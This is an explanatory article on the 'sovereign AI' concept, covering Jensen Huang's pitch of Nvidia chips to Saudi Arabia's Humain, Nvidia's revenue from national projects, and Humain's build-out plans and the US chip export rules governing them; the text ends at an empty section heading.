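# Sovereign AI at the 2025 Saudi-US Investment Forum: Jensen Huang's pitch to the Gulf

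## What is sovereign AI, and how did Nvidia come to promote it?

On 13 May 2025, at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Riyadh, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, announced that the company would supply AI chips to Humain. Saudi Arabia had launched Humain that month as a state-backed AI company under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. To ship the chips, Nvidia needed an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send controlled goods to a given buyer abroad.

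By the 2025 forum, Huang had spent about eighteen months telling governments and investors that every country needs "sovereign AI". People use the phrase both loosely and strictly, and a country can meet the loose definition while falling far short of the strict one.

### Two definitions

Nvidia defined sovereign AI in a February 2024 post on its blog, Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Lee includes both the physical machines and the models that local teams train on local data, including data in regional dialects.

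Dale (2025) uses a stricter definition in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, a survey of what governments around the world were doing in the name of sovereign AI. To him, true sovereignty means control over everything from data collection to the deployment and governance of the finished system, without dependence on foreign platforms or companies. He calls this "full-stack" sovereignty and thinks China is arguably the only country that has it. The United States relies on foreign suppliers for some essential steps, but he treats it as sovereign in practice because it has enough influence over them.

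How hard sovereign AI is to achieve depends on what it means for a country to have its "own" infrastructure. A state that buys foreign chips and installs them on its soil legally owns that infrastructure. On Dale's reading, it would also need to make the chips or have some leverage over whoever does. Many countries could meet Nvidia's definition with enough money and a few years, but hardly any could meet Dale's.

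### The AI stack

The AI stack is the industry's name for the layers that AI depends on. Energy and land are at the bottom. An AI data centre needs a large, steady supply of electricity, and no single company controls the world's supply. An energy exporter such as Saudi Arabia starts with an advantage at this level.

Chips come next, and control over them is the most concentrated. Most AI models train and run on a type of chip called a GPU. Nvidia designs GPUs and had around 80% of the world market in 2025, by Dale's figure, though estimates vary with the method of counting. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, using machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. As of mid-2025, the machines needed for the most advanced chips came from one supplier, ASML of the Netherlands. ASML relies on American technology, and US pressure has kept it from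 selling those machines to China. China has a parallel chain at a lower technical level, in which Huawei designs the chips, SMIC manufactures them and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment makes the printing machines. Dale considers chip designers elsewhere, such as Tenstorrent in Canada and Samsung in South Korea, risky bets for national infrastructure. He concludes that a country that is not already an AI superpower probably cannot reach sovereignty in chips.

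Data centres house, cool and connect the chips so that customers can use them remotely. Three American companies had about two thirds of the global cloud market in 2024: Amazon with 32%, Microsoft with 23% and Google with 10%. Alibaba and Tencent have a noticeable presence in Asia. The industry calls the largest cloud providers hyperscalers.

Models, the trained programs that produce text, images or decisions, are the layer above the data centres. American and Chinese companies lead, but smaller countries have had some success. In mid-2023 Falcon-40B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, displaced Meta's LLaMA at the top of a public ranking of open models. France has Mistral, which performs well for its size. Models need data, and a country may hold data that no foreign company has in quantity, such as its public records or recordings of its dialects. The top layer is applications,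 the tools that a hospital or a bank uses. Local firms can build these on a foreign model as easily as on a domestic one.

### What an AI factory does

Nvidia mostly offers governments the middle of this stack, which it calls an "AI factory", meaning a data centre built to train and run AI models. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy*, a public conversation held earlier in May 2025, Huang explained that an AI factory takes in energy and produces tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces.

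In rough outline, electricity powers racks of GPUs, along with the cooling and the network that allow thousands of chips to work as one machine. Huang said one Nvidia system weighs a ton and a half and costs $3 million. Software cuts text, images or recordings into tokens, which the machine handles as numbers. During training, the GPUs pass huge numbers of tokens through a model and gradually adjust its internal values so that its predictions come closer to the data. When someone sends the trained model a request, software cuts that into tokens too. The GPUs calculate a likely next token, add it to the sequence and repeat until the answer is complete. Other software then turns the tokens into words or pictures or, in Huang's more ambitious examples, protein structures or steering commands.

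An ordinary data centre stores files and runs software, and for most organisations it is a cost. Huang prefers to call an AI data centre a "factory" because it takes in a raw material and produces something its owner can sell. By early 2026 he was telling investors on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that "compute equals revenues", where compute means the computing power used to train and run models.

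The word also moves the purchase into a different part of a government's budget. In the Milken Institute conversation, Huang placed AI third in a line of national infrastructures, after energy and the internet, and said that any country with spare energy would want to take part. A ministry that thinks of AI as something like power stations will ask how many gigawatts to build. Huang put the price at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress put the company's revenue opportunity at about $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, the chip generation on sale at the time of the Riyadh forum, and at $40 billion for its successor. The two executives spoke fifteen months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about 40 to 50 percent of the cost of a Blackwell factory goes to Nvidia.

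The analogy with a power station is weak in one respect, because the value of a token depends on the model that generated it, while a kilowatt-hour is worth the same from any plant. A country can own an AI factory without having a good model of its own to run there.

### From European policy to Nvidia's earnings calls

Nvidia did not invent the idea of sovereign AI, which Dale traces to around 2020, when European policymakers were debating digital sovereignty and data protection. Nvidia was already working with governments by then through AI Nations, a programme it started in 2019 to help countries train engineers and build local AI industries.

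Dale credits Huang with making the concept widely known, beginning with an earnings call in November 2023. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) dates the call to 21 November. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had tripled in a year to $18.12 billion, and investors wanted to know where more growth would come from. In Nvidia's results statement (2023), Huang described demand as a series of waves, with start-ups, consumer internet companies and the global cloud providers moving first. He listed nations and regional cloud companies among the next buyers, and said they were "investing in AI clouds to serve local demand".

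The explainer of February 2024 addressed a wider audience and added the case for countries themselves. Lee lists projects in France, Italy, India, Japan and Singapore, and the supercomputers she describes all use Nvidia hardware. The French one, which the cloud company Scaleway was building, had 1,016 GPUs, compared with the several hundred thousand that Humain would plan to buy a year later. The Italian project shows how loosely the term was used from the start. Fastweb was to build the country's most powerful Nvidia-based supercomputer and train a language model in Italian, but Fastweb belonged to Swisscom, whose majority owner is the Swiss government.

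Huang also promoted sovereign AI to governments in person. At London Tech Week, a few weeks after Riyadh, he praised Britain's AI researchers but called the country the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure. Dale found the criticism "somewhat self-serving". That same month, Nvidia announced plans for 20 AI factories across Europe. Soon after Huang's London appearance, the British government pledged £2 billion for its AI strategy, half of it for compute by 2030. It had cut earlier commitments less than a year before. The timing does not prove that Huang influenced the decision, and the government had already published an AI plan in January.

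### What governments want from it

Governments had their own reasons to listen to Nvidia. More than 70 countries and territories have published national AI strategies, and Dale finds that the importance of each motive for seeking sovereignty varies from place to place.

One reason governments want sovereign AI is security. A government that runs critical services on foreign AI may worry about hidden access or influence operations. Control of data is a related concern, since information held by a foreign company may fall under foreign law. The South Korean search company Naver has tried to win business from governments uneasy about American control of data by offering them tailored models. Some governments also want to write their own rules on transparency and fairness, which is harder when a few foreign companies set the standards in practice.

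Language and culture matter most where the leading models serve a population badly. Singapore supports SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages including Thai, Tamil and Burmese. A group of 20 European organisations has €37.4 million to build open models by 2028 for all 24 official languages of the European Union and several others. The economic motive is the hope that a domestic AI industry will grow around domestic computing power, and that the country will avoid being locked into one foreign supplier.

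Governments also fear being cut off from foreign technology. In Europe this fear grew after Donald Trump returned to office, as officials considered that Washington might use technology as a weapon in a trade dispute. Malaysia came under direct pressure in May 2025, when it announced that Huawei servers would power its national AI system, then quickly withdrew the plan after the United States objected.

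These aims depend on different layers of the AI stack. A good Burmese model needs Burmese data, skilled people and a moderate amount of compute, and it matters little who made the chips. Keeping medical records at home requires a domestic data centre and a trustworthy operator. Protection against a cut-off is much harder to get, because the chip supply is the most likely thing to be cut, and a country that has just ordered several hundred thousand chips from an American company has more to lose from that than before. An AI factory can therefore serve one of a government's aims but not another, even if the government expects it to serve both.

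### What Nvidia wants from governments

Nvidia has a financial reason to seek states as customers. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, its data centre business brought in $194 billion, a little over half of it from the five largest cloud companies. That leaves Nvidia exposed if one or two of them spend less. Some hyperscalers also compete with Nvidia by designing their own AI chips. Most states have no plans to do so, and some are very rich. Dale describes states as the next "deep pockets" after the hyperscalers and gives the PIF's size as $925 billion.

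Kress said on the February 2026 call that sovereign AI revenue had more than tripled over the fiscal year, to over $30 billion. Nvidia (2026) gives total revenue as $215.9 billion, so sovereign AI made up about 14% of it. The growth rates imply a share of roughly 8% or less the year before. Kress named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources. Saudi Arabia was not among them, although the Riyadh announcement came early in that fiscal year.

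Kress said on the August 2026 call that sovereign revenue had risen 35% in one quarter and had again more than tripled over twelve months. Fortune (2026) presented her remarks on Nvidia's range of customers as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble. Hyperscalers had bought $49 billion of data centre products in the quarter, and all other customers had bought $40 billion. She counted sovereign buyers in the second group, which she expected to make up roughly half of the business.

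The term "sovereign" fits some of this money only loosely. Kress said that the sales went mainly through regional neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs. A government may give such a company land and power without buying any chips itself. Kress also said that hyperscalers were renting neocloud capacity to supplement their own, so part of the demand that appears to come from other customers comes from hyperscalers. The $30 billion is therefore best read as sales that Nvidia associates with national projects, and it probably overstates what governments themselves spend.

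Nvidia also earns money from these projects after the sale. "We get paid twice", Kress said in August, describing one such arrangement. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity if other customers do not take it, which reassures lenders. In return, it receives a share of the rental income above the guaranteed minimum.

China is also a factor, because US export controls have shut Nvidia out of most of a market that Huang expected to reach about $50 billion a year. In the Milken Institute conversation, he argued against tight limits on exports to other countries as well. He said that Huawei would step in if Nvidia stayed away from a market, and that the aim should be to "make the American standard the global standard". Nvidia thus promoted domestic AI production to foreign governments while telling Americans that the resulting sales would keep the world building on American technology.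 These claims are compatible under Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI, which permits imported chips, but conflict under Dale's.

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, and that Kress would serve as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. Five days later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than six times its revenue in the quarter when Huang first described nations as customers to investors.

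## What did Huang and Saudi officials say and agree in Riyadh?

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025, and Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh the next day. Fortune (2025) listed Huang, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Elon Musk among the executives who joined Trump at the forum. Trump wanted the Saudis to invest $400 billion in the United States on top of the $600 billion the crown prince had promised in January. Huang's announcement concerned goods going from the United States to Saudi Arabia.

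### On stage and in the press releases

CNBC quoted part of Huang's speech in a report that Newsio republished as *Nvidia sending 18,000 of its top AI chips to Saudi Arabia* (2025). He said he was delighted to help celebrate the "grand opening" of Humain. He called it "an incredible vision" for the kingdom to build its own AI infrastructure "so that you could participate and help shape the future" of the technology. He said Saudi Arabia was "rich with energy" and that Nvidia's supercomputers, "which are essentially AI factories", would transform that energy. A Bloomberg story in Gulf News paraphrased him as saying that AI needs a lot of power and that an energy-rich country could use Nvidia's technology to put its energy to new uses.

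Huang made his case most directly in that day's press releases: "AI, like electricity and internet, is essential infrastructure for every nation." The word "sovereign" also comes from the releases. Nvidia (2025) announced under its headline that the kingdom would lead the world "With Sovereign AI Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA". The company also reported Huang as saying that the effort would use sovereign AI infrastructure and expertise to put Saudi Arabia among the leaders in large-scale AI. The word does not appear in his direct quotations in the releases or in the sentences CNBC quoted. On stage, he offered the Saudis a part in shaping AI, a more modest promise than independence.

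### From energy to digital labour

Huang explained the reasoning behind these remarks more fully in other talks that month. At the Milken Institute he said AI counts as infrastructure because it affects almost every industry, from finance and health care to logistics, so other industries will come to rely on AI factories. He expected tens of gigawatts of these factories to be built around the world within about ten years. In his keynote at the Computex trade fair in Taipei on 19 May, he said that AI, like electricity and the internet, "needs factories", according to Nvidia's account.

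This shows at most that every nation needs AI. A country can import AI more easily than it can import electricity, since a data centre in Virginia can answer a request typed in Jeddah. After the keynote, Huang gave a further reason for building the factory in Saudi Arabia, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). He said that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have "an abundance of energy and a shortage of labor", and that the size of their populations limits what they can become. With AI, he said, they could turn energy into "digital labor and robotics labor".

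That labour would consist of tokens, which make up the work of a software agent or the commands that steer a robot. Huang thought his industry would then be paid from the roughly $50 trillion the world spends on operations and capital, instead of from IT budgets, which he put at about $1 trillion worldwide. He said he would hire an AI agent at $100,000 a year "in a heartbeat".

Energy and labour are separate reasons, though. Cheap energy is a reason to produce AI in Saudi Arabia, while a shortage of workers is a reason to use it. A Saudi company short of staff could rent agents that run abroad, and a Saudi AI factory could sell every token to foreigners without easing the labour shortage. Huang's argument connects the two only if Saudi employers use much of what the kingdom's AI factories make.

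Nvidia's main selling point is performance per watt, and Stratechery's Ben Thompson asked Huang whether that matters less where power is easy to get, as in the Gulf. Huang answered with a hypothetical one-gigawatt factory that costs $30 billion for land, buildings, power and operation, and $50 billion for computing equipment. A rival's chips with half the performance per watt would need two such sites for the same output, which would cost $60 billion before any computing equipment. To beat Nvidia's total of $80 billion, the rival would have to equip both sites for less than $20 billion, a fifth of Nvidia's price per gigawatt. Huang said that with a bad enough chip, "even free is not cheap enough". On his figures, this is true of any chip with less than three eighths of Nvidia's performance per watt. But cheap land and power reduce the $30 billion, so his argument is weaker in Saudi Arabia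 than almost anywhere else.

### What the Saudi officials wanted

Three Saudi officials gave statements for the press releases, and all talked about the kingdom's standing in the world. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, spoke of its ambition "to lead in AI and advanced digital infrastructure". Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, thanked Nvidia and called Saudi Arabia "a partner of choice in shaping the future of AI". Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), hoped to make the kingdom a leader among economies driven by data and AI. None mentioned depending less on foreign suppliers. Alswaha also shared a session with Musk at the forum. According to *Elon Musk in Riyadh* (2025), published by his ministry, MCIT, he opened it by saying that relations with the United States were moving from an economy based on energy to one driven by innovation.

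Amin said in Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN* that the kingdom can host computing power "not only to meet domestic demand, but also as an export opportunity". He considers energy the biggest constraint on AI worldwide and thinks few other regions can offer it along with land, cooling and connections at scale. He listed "data-embassy frameworks" among the attractions, meaning rules that let a foreign customer's data sit on Saudi soil but stay under the customer's own law. In February 2026 he told a PIF forum that the kingdom aimed to become the world's largest exporter of tokens, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world's largest AI token exporter* (2026).

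Some of this trade already existed in 2025. Amin told Semafor that a Saudi site Humain ran with the American chipmaker Groq had users in more than 130 countries. Alswaha, speaking for the government, described the same aim in February 2026. He said the kingdom was securing its place as a global hub by investing in computing and capital, according to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026).

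National independence comes up less often. According to Oxford Business Group's headline, Amin wants "innovation sovereignty" through ownership of the architecture and the intellectual property. Buying chips does little to advance that goal, which concerns designs and software. The release on the Humain partnership, also from Nvidia (2025), promised secure infrastructure for "sovereign AI models", but the same sentence offered it to industries "across Saudi Arabia and worldwide".

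The same building can serve both aims, but they require different decisions about how to use it. A government that wants independence would reserve capacity for its ministries, hospitals and universities, and might accept that some of it stands idle, while an exporter would sell capacity to whoever pays most. The exporter also needs customers who have not built enough AI factories of their own, which is in tension with Huang's advice that every nation should have the infrastructure. The officials' statements support the export business far more strongly than the goal of independence.

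### The terms of May 2025

The two releases covered several projects, and they were much firmer about some than about others.

| Saudi party | What the releases announced | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Humain | A first phase of 18,000 GB300 chips, with Nvidia's networking | Stated plan, without a price or delivery date |
| Humain | AI factories of up to 500 megawatts, with "several hundred thousand" Nvidia GPUs over five years | Projection |
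| SDAIA | Up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs for a "sovereign AI factory", and smart-city projects | Stated plan with a maximum and no minimum |
| Humain | Omniverse, Nvidia's software for simulating factories and robots | Stated plan, without a date |
| Developers, citizens and scientists | Training for thousands of people in AI, simulation and robotics | Stated plan, without a budget or schedule |
| Aramco Digital, the state oil company's technology arm | Computing infrastructure and an engineering and robotics centre that includes Nvidia platforms | Stated plan, without quantities |

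The sale of 18,000 chips came closest to a commitment. Huang announced it himself, and the releases called it the first phase of deployment but described the 500 megawatts as "projected" and "up to". CNBC reported that the chips would go into a 500-megawatt data centre, though they would use only a small part of its capacity. If the planned "several hundred thousand" chips means 300,000, the first phase was 6% of the total and would need about 30 megawatts, assuming power rises in proportion to the number of chips.

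Nvidia and Humain did not publish a contract even for the first phase. Nvidia attached the standard notice under American securities law that forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance", and it listed Huang's sentence about building infrastructure with Humain as one of those statements. Nvidia named risks ranging from the world economy to manufacturing defects, but it did not name export controls, although it needed a licence to ship any GB300s to Humain.

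Other American companies also made agreements with Humain that week, according to Combs (2025), in *Nvidia, AWS and AMD announce Humain AI partnerships on Trump's Saudi visit*, and Rogelberg (2025), in *Nvidia's huge deal with AI startup Humain*. They included AMD, with a $10 billion plan for 500 megawatts over five years; Amazon, with a $5 billion "AI Zone"; and Cisco.

### What Huang told Americans

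In the Stratechery interview, which reached a largely American business audience, Huang also defended the sale as good for the United States. He called the AI Diffusion Rule "exactly wrong for America". The rule would have capped chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration was dropping it that month. Huang told reporters at Computex that its end was "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025).

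Huang first objected that the chip export rule protected one layer of the AI stack at the expense of the others. He argued that America has to lead in chips, factories, models and applications together, and that limiting chip exports weakens its position in all of them.

Huang also argued that a platform grows through its installed base, the number of machines already running on it. A larger installed base attracts more developers, who write more and better applications, which sell more machines and enlarge the installed base again. Huang credited this loop for Nvidia's own success. Much of the loop depends on CUDA, the software platform on which developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, because moving a large body of CUDA code to another company's chips takes time and money. Huang said that if American companies stay out of a market, its developers will build up a rival platform, which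 will then spread to other countries. He therefore argued that policy should speed up the adoption of American technology "everywhere before it's too late".

Thompson suggested that the Saudi and Emirati deals had taken American policy halfway to where Huang wanted it. Huang replied that staying out of China was about 90% of the problem, since half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and agreed that the Gulf deals had got "10% done". The installed-base argument depends on developers, and Saudi Arabia has far fewer of them than China. It also assumes that customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from someone else. If they waited or bought less instead, rival platforms would not gain.

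### Independence for the buyer, reliance for Washington

Huang had made a very different-sounding pitch to Gulf governments in Dubai in February 2024, when he told the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, that a country's AI "codifies your culture" and that "you own your own data". Nvidia published its account under the title *NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI*. By August 2026 the company had retitled the post *Every Country Needs AI* and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with AI "adapted for each country", but left Huang's quotes unchanged. The new phrase describes a product that suits the customer but no longer suggests that the customer controls it.

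The training programme in the Riyadh terms could serve both pitches. It would teach AI skills to thousands of people, a step towards Saudi Arabia having its own workforce, which Nvidia includes in its definition of sovereign AI. Those people would also be potential developers on an American platform, which is what matters to Washington. The releases named only general fields for the training, such as simulation and robotics, so many of the skills could carry over to other hardware, but any code the trainees later write for CUDA would be hard to move.

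Whether both pitches can be true depends on what the buyer wants to control, as does the definition of sovereign AI. SDAIA could keep government records in Riyadh and train an Arabic model on them using only American chips. The kingdom would then rely less on foreign cloud companies and more on a foreign chipmaker. But the installed base is valuable to the United States partly because a buyer would have to spend a lot to change suppliers.

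Amin has already ruled out Huawei as an alternative to American suppliers. In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for American approval, he said of buying Huawei equipment, "In our case, I will never do that." Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) describes the pledge as one of the guarantees that Humain had given American officials. Humain can also buy from AMD and Groq, which should help it on price, but both are American companies, like Nvidia. How much this reliance on American suppliers matters depends on what Washington can still demand once the chips are in place, and on what Humain could run if new ones stopped coming.

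### The second forum, in Washington

Huang and Alswaha discussed the subject again on 19 November 2025 at a second US-Saudi investment forum, held at the Kennedy Center during the crown prince's visit to Washington. Alswaha chaired a session with Huang and Musk. The transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang discuss* (2025) was translated into Chinese and back, so it is a guide to their arguments but not their exact words.

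Huang repeated the infrastructure argument, saying that every company, industry and country will use AI, and he praised Saudi Arabia for turning its refineries into AI factories. He also gave a technical reason for building factories around the world, which had not been part of his reported remarks in Riyadh. He said older software mostly retrieved material that someone had made in advance, whereas AI generates a new answer for each user and each request, so it needs computers running whenever someone uses it. This explains why the world needs more computing power but has little bearing on which country should own it.

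The discussion of labour had changed with the audience. In May, Huang had presented digital labour as a remedy for a shortage of workers, but to Americans he presented it as something that would leave them with plenty to do. Alswaha described the crown prince's hope of adding tens of millions of robots to the workforce, then asked about the worry that this would put people out of work. Musk predicted that work would become optional. Huang was more careful, saying that "Everybody's jobs will be different" (Boak, 2025, *Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing*). He expected people to become busier because they would have time for projects they had put off, and he gave the example of radiologists, whose numbers had grown although AI now does much of the image analysis.

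The export side of the Saudi plan was now much more prominent. Huang marvelled that Humain, a start-up with almost no revenue, was about to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Musk's company xAI. Alswaha recalled that the United States had helped Saudi Arabia build its energy economy, and said the kingdom would now put capital, energy and land into the American AI ecosystem. MCIT's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025) described the session as strengthening Saudi Arabia's position as a global hub for AI computing. Kahn's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (2025) noted that Huang named Humain three times on Nvidia's earnings call later that day, where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also came up.

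At the forum, Trump asked Huang whether any other country could compete with the Blackwell chip. "Not yet, sir," Huang answered. In May, he had argued against export limits partly because foreign competitors "have caught up". He may have meant in models and research, since he went on to praise the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, though he also called Huawei formidable. If no foreign chip could match Blackwell in late 2025, a country that the US refused to supply would have had to use a worse chip, and the risk of losing that country to a rival platform was smaller than Huang had suggested.

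## Where have the chips gone since, and under what rules?

In September 2026, almost sixteen months after the Riyadh announcement, Humain opened its own cloud with a few hundred Nvidia B300s, which belong to the same Blackwell generation as the GB300. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) put the capacity at 1.1 megawatts. Humain's next purchase allows 14 megawatts for about 6,000 B300s, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1.1 megawatts would run about 470. Customers were already using more than 90% of the cluster, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. They included the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

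The 18,000 GB300s Huang announced on stage are harder to trace. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) listed what Humain had running in September, including the B300 cloud, a set of AMD chips and some Qualcomm accelerators, but no GB300 cluster. Some of the GB300s may have arrived without publicity. Even so, Humain is behind the schedule Amin gave in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that he expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each.

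### What Humain has announced

Humain's plans grew much faster than its cloud did. At the Washington forum in November 2025, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years. In May, it had planned to deploy several hundred thousand over five years, all in Saudi Arabia. The new total included GPUs for data centres in the United States, but Humain did not say how many would go to each country.

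Two American companies were to use much of the Saudi share. Amazon would install and manage up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh. Musk's xAI would develop a site of more than 500 megawatts with Humain and partner with it to launch the first 18,000 GB300s. Humain expected the xAI sites to help train future versions of Grok, xAI's model, and to run it for users.

The Amazon project has since become smaller or slower. *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, published by the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) in September 2026, describes up to 50 megawatts by 2028, with Amazon's own Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's. Even if every chip were Nvidia's, 50 megawatts would power only about 16,000 at Humain's current ratio of chips to megawatts.

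Humain has begun building at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) says the first 100 megawatts of a 360-megawatt phase are due in 2028, but Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says the site will open in stages from late 2027. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement in October to take up to 50 megawatts there. In Riyadh, Humain was still seeking a builder in mid-October for another 100-megawatt site, estimated to cost $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

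The most specific Nvidia plan also dates from October 2026, when Humain said it would add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), drawing on The National, divides this into 14 megawatts of B300s, starting in late 2026, and 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 70 megawatts, and Humain's cloud would get the other 20. The Vera Rubin part still depended on final agreements.

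Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts are in addition to its earlier targets. For its own cloud, at least, they probably aren't. In September it was aiming for roughly 35 megawatts by mid-2027, and the 1.1 megawatts already running, the 14 megawatts of B300s and the 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin add up to 35.1.

### The plans in megawatts

Dividing 84 megawatts by 27,000 GPUs gives 3.1 kilowatts per chip. That ratio lets readers compare promises that Humain and its partners made in different units.

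| Stage | Nvidia GPUs | Power at 3.1 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Running in Humain's cloud, September 2026 | About 470 (estimate) | 1.1 MW (reported) |
| First phase, announced May 2025 | 18,000 | 56 MW |
| Addition announced October 2026 | About 27,000 | 84 MW (reported) |
| US approval, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 109 MW |
| Amazon's Riyadh zone, as announced November 2025 | Up to 150,000 | 470 MW |
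| Full plan for Saudi Arabia and the US, November 2025 | Up to 600,000 | 1,870 MW |

The ratio is only a rough guide, because it changes with each generation of chips and with how much of the cooling and networking a company counts. Humain's plan works out to 2.3 kilowatts for a B300 and 3.3 for a Vera Rubin chip. According to EnterpriseAM, Amin told the Financial Times in 2025 that the first 18,000 chips would go into a 50-megawatt site, which works out to 2.8 kilowatts each. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman used 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each. The May 2025 announcement implied about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, if "several hundred thousand" meant 300,000 chips in 500 megawatts. That figure now looks too low. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 500 megawatts would hold about 160,000 chips.

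The bottom row is close to the 1.9 gigawatts Humain was aiming to have in Saudi Arabia by 2030, but this is partly a coincidence. Some of the 600,000 GPUs would be in the United States, and Humain also wants up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030 from a joint venture with AMD and Cisco, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

### Who pays

The publicly committed money is also small compared with the plans. In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide $667 million for GPUs, substations and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These were the first deals under a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts. At Huang's price of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, $667 million would pay for 11 to 13 megawatts of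 finished AI factory, and the full $1.2 billion would pay for less than a tenth of the 250 megawatts.

Humain needs other investors because the PIF has told the companies it owns to draw less on state money, according to a financial adviser cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain was trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres and preparing to sell shares to the public, which Amin aimed to do in 2029. By November the state oil company Aramco had taken 49% of Humain in a deal that brought in SR9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) for future investment. The November financing, the Aramco money and the fund, if Humain raises it, come to less than $6 billion. Amin had put the cost of the build-out at around $77 billion, and Humain has since raised its 2030 target from 1.9 gigawatts to 3. Customers such as Amazon may pay for their own chips, which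 would cut Humain's bill considerably.

Foreign investment may also help Humain get chips. Soliman told Hancock that Humain and its Emirati counterpart G42 can keep their access to American technology by bringing in foreign investors, and possibly an American majority. Aramco's money does not help with that because Aramco is a Saudi state company.

### The export rules up to mid-2026

Exporters needed a licence to send advanced American AI chips to Saudi Arabia before the AI Diffusion Rule, and they still need one now that the rule is gone. US export law puts China in group D:5, for countries under American arms embargoes, and Saudi Arabia in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Both groups already required licences for the chips before the rule, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

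The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the exceptions. Eighteen allies could keep buying freely. Most other countries could buy small quantities, and data-centre operators that passed an American review could buy more.

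Saudi Arabia was not one of the eighteen, so it would have faced a national ceiling equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips through 2027, not counting chips covered by the special arrangements for approved operators. A GB300 has about two and a half to four times the rated performance of an H100, so Humain's first 18,000 would have used up most or all of the ceiling.

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and went back to deciding on chip exports case by case. On 19 November the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. Soliman, who supports the exports, asked the department in his Middle East Institute memo to publish them, because chipmakers and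 data-centre operators could not plan without knowing the terms.

The approval covers more than the first 18,000 GB300s, but not enough to include the October plan as well. Together they total 45,000 chips, including 21,000 Vera Rubins, each of which should count as more than one GB300. Humain will probably need another approval before mid-2027 unless the American customer has its own licence.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates out of group D:4 and into A:5, a group of close partners. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, can now import AI chips without individual licences, as can the Emirati subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and others. Hancock reports that the arrangement lasts only until 2027 for G42 unless the company changes its structure. Saudi Arabia had not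 received the same status by September, so an American company faces less paperwork and less risk of delay if it builds a data centre in the Emirates.

### The rule of November 2026

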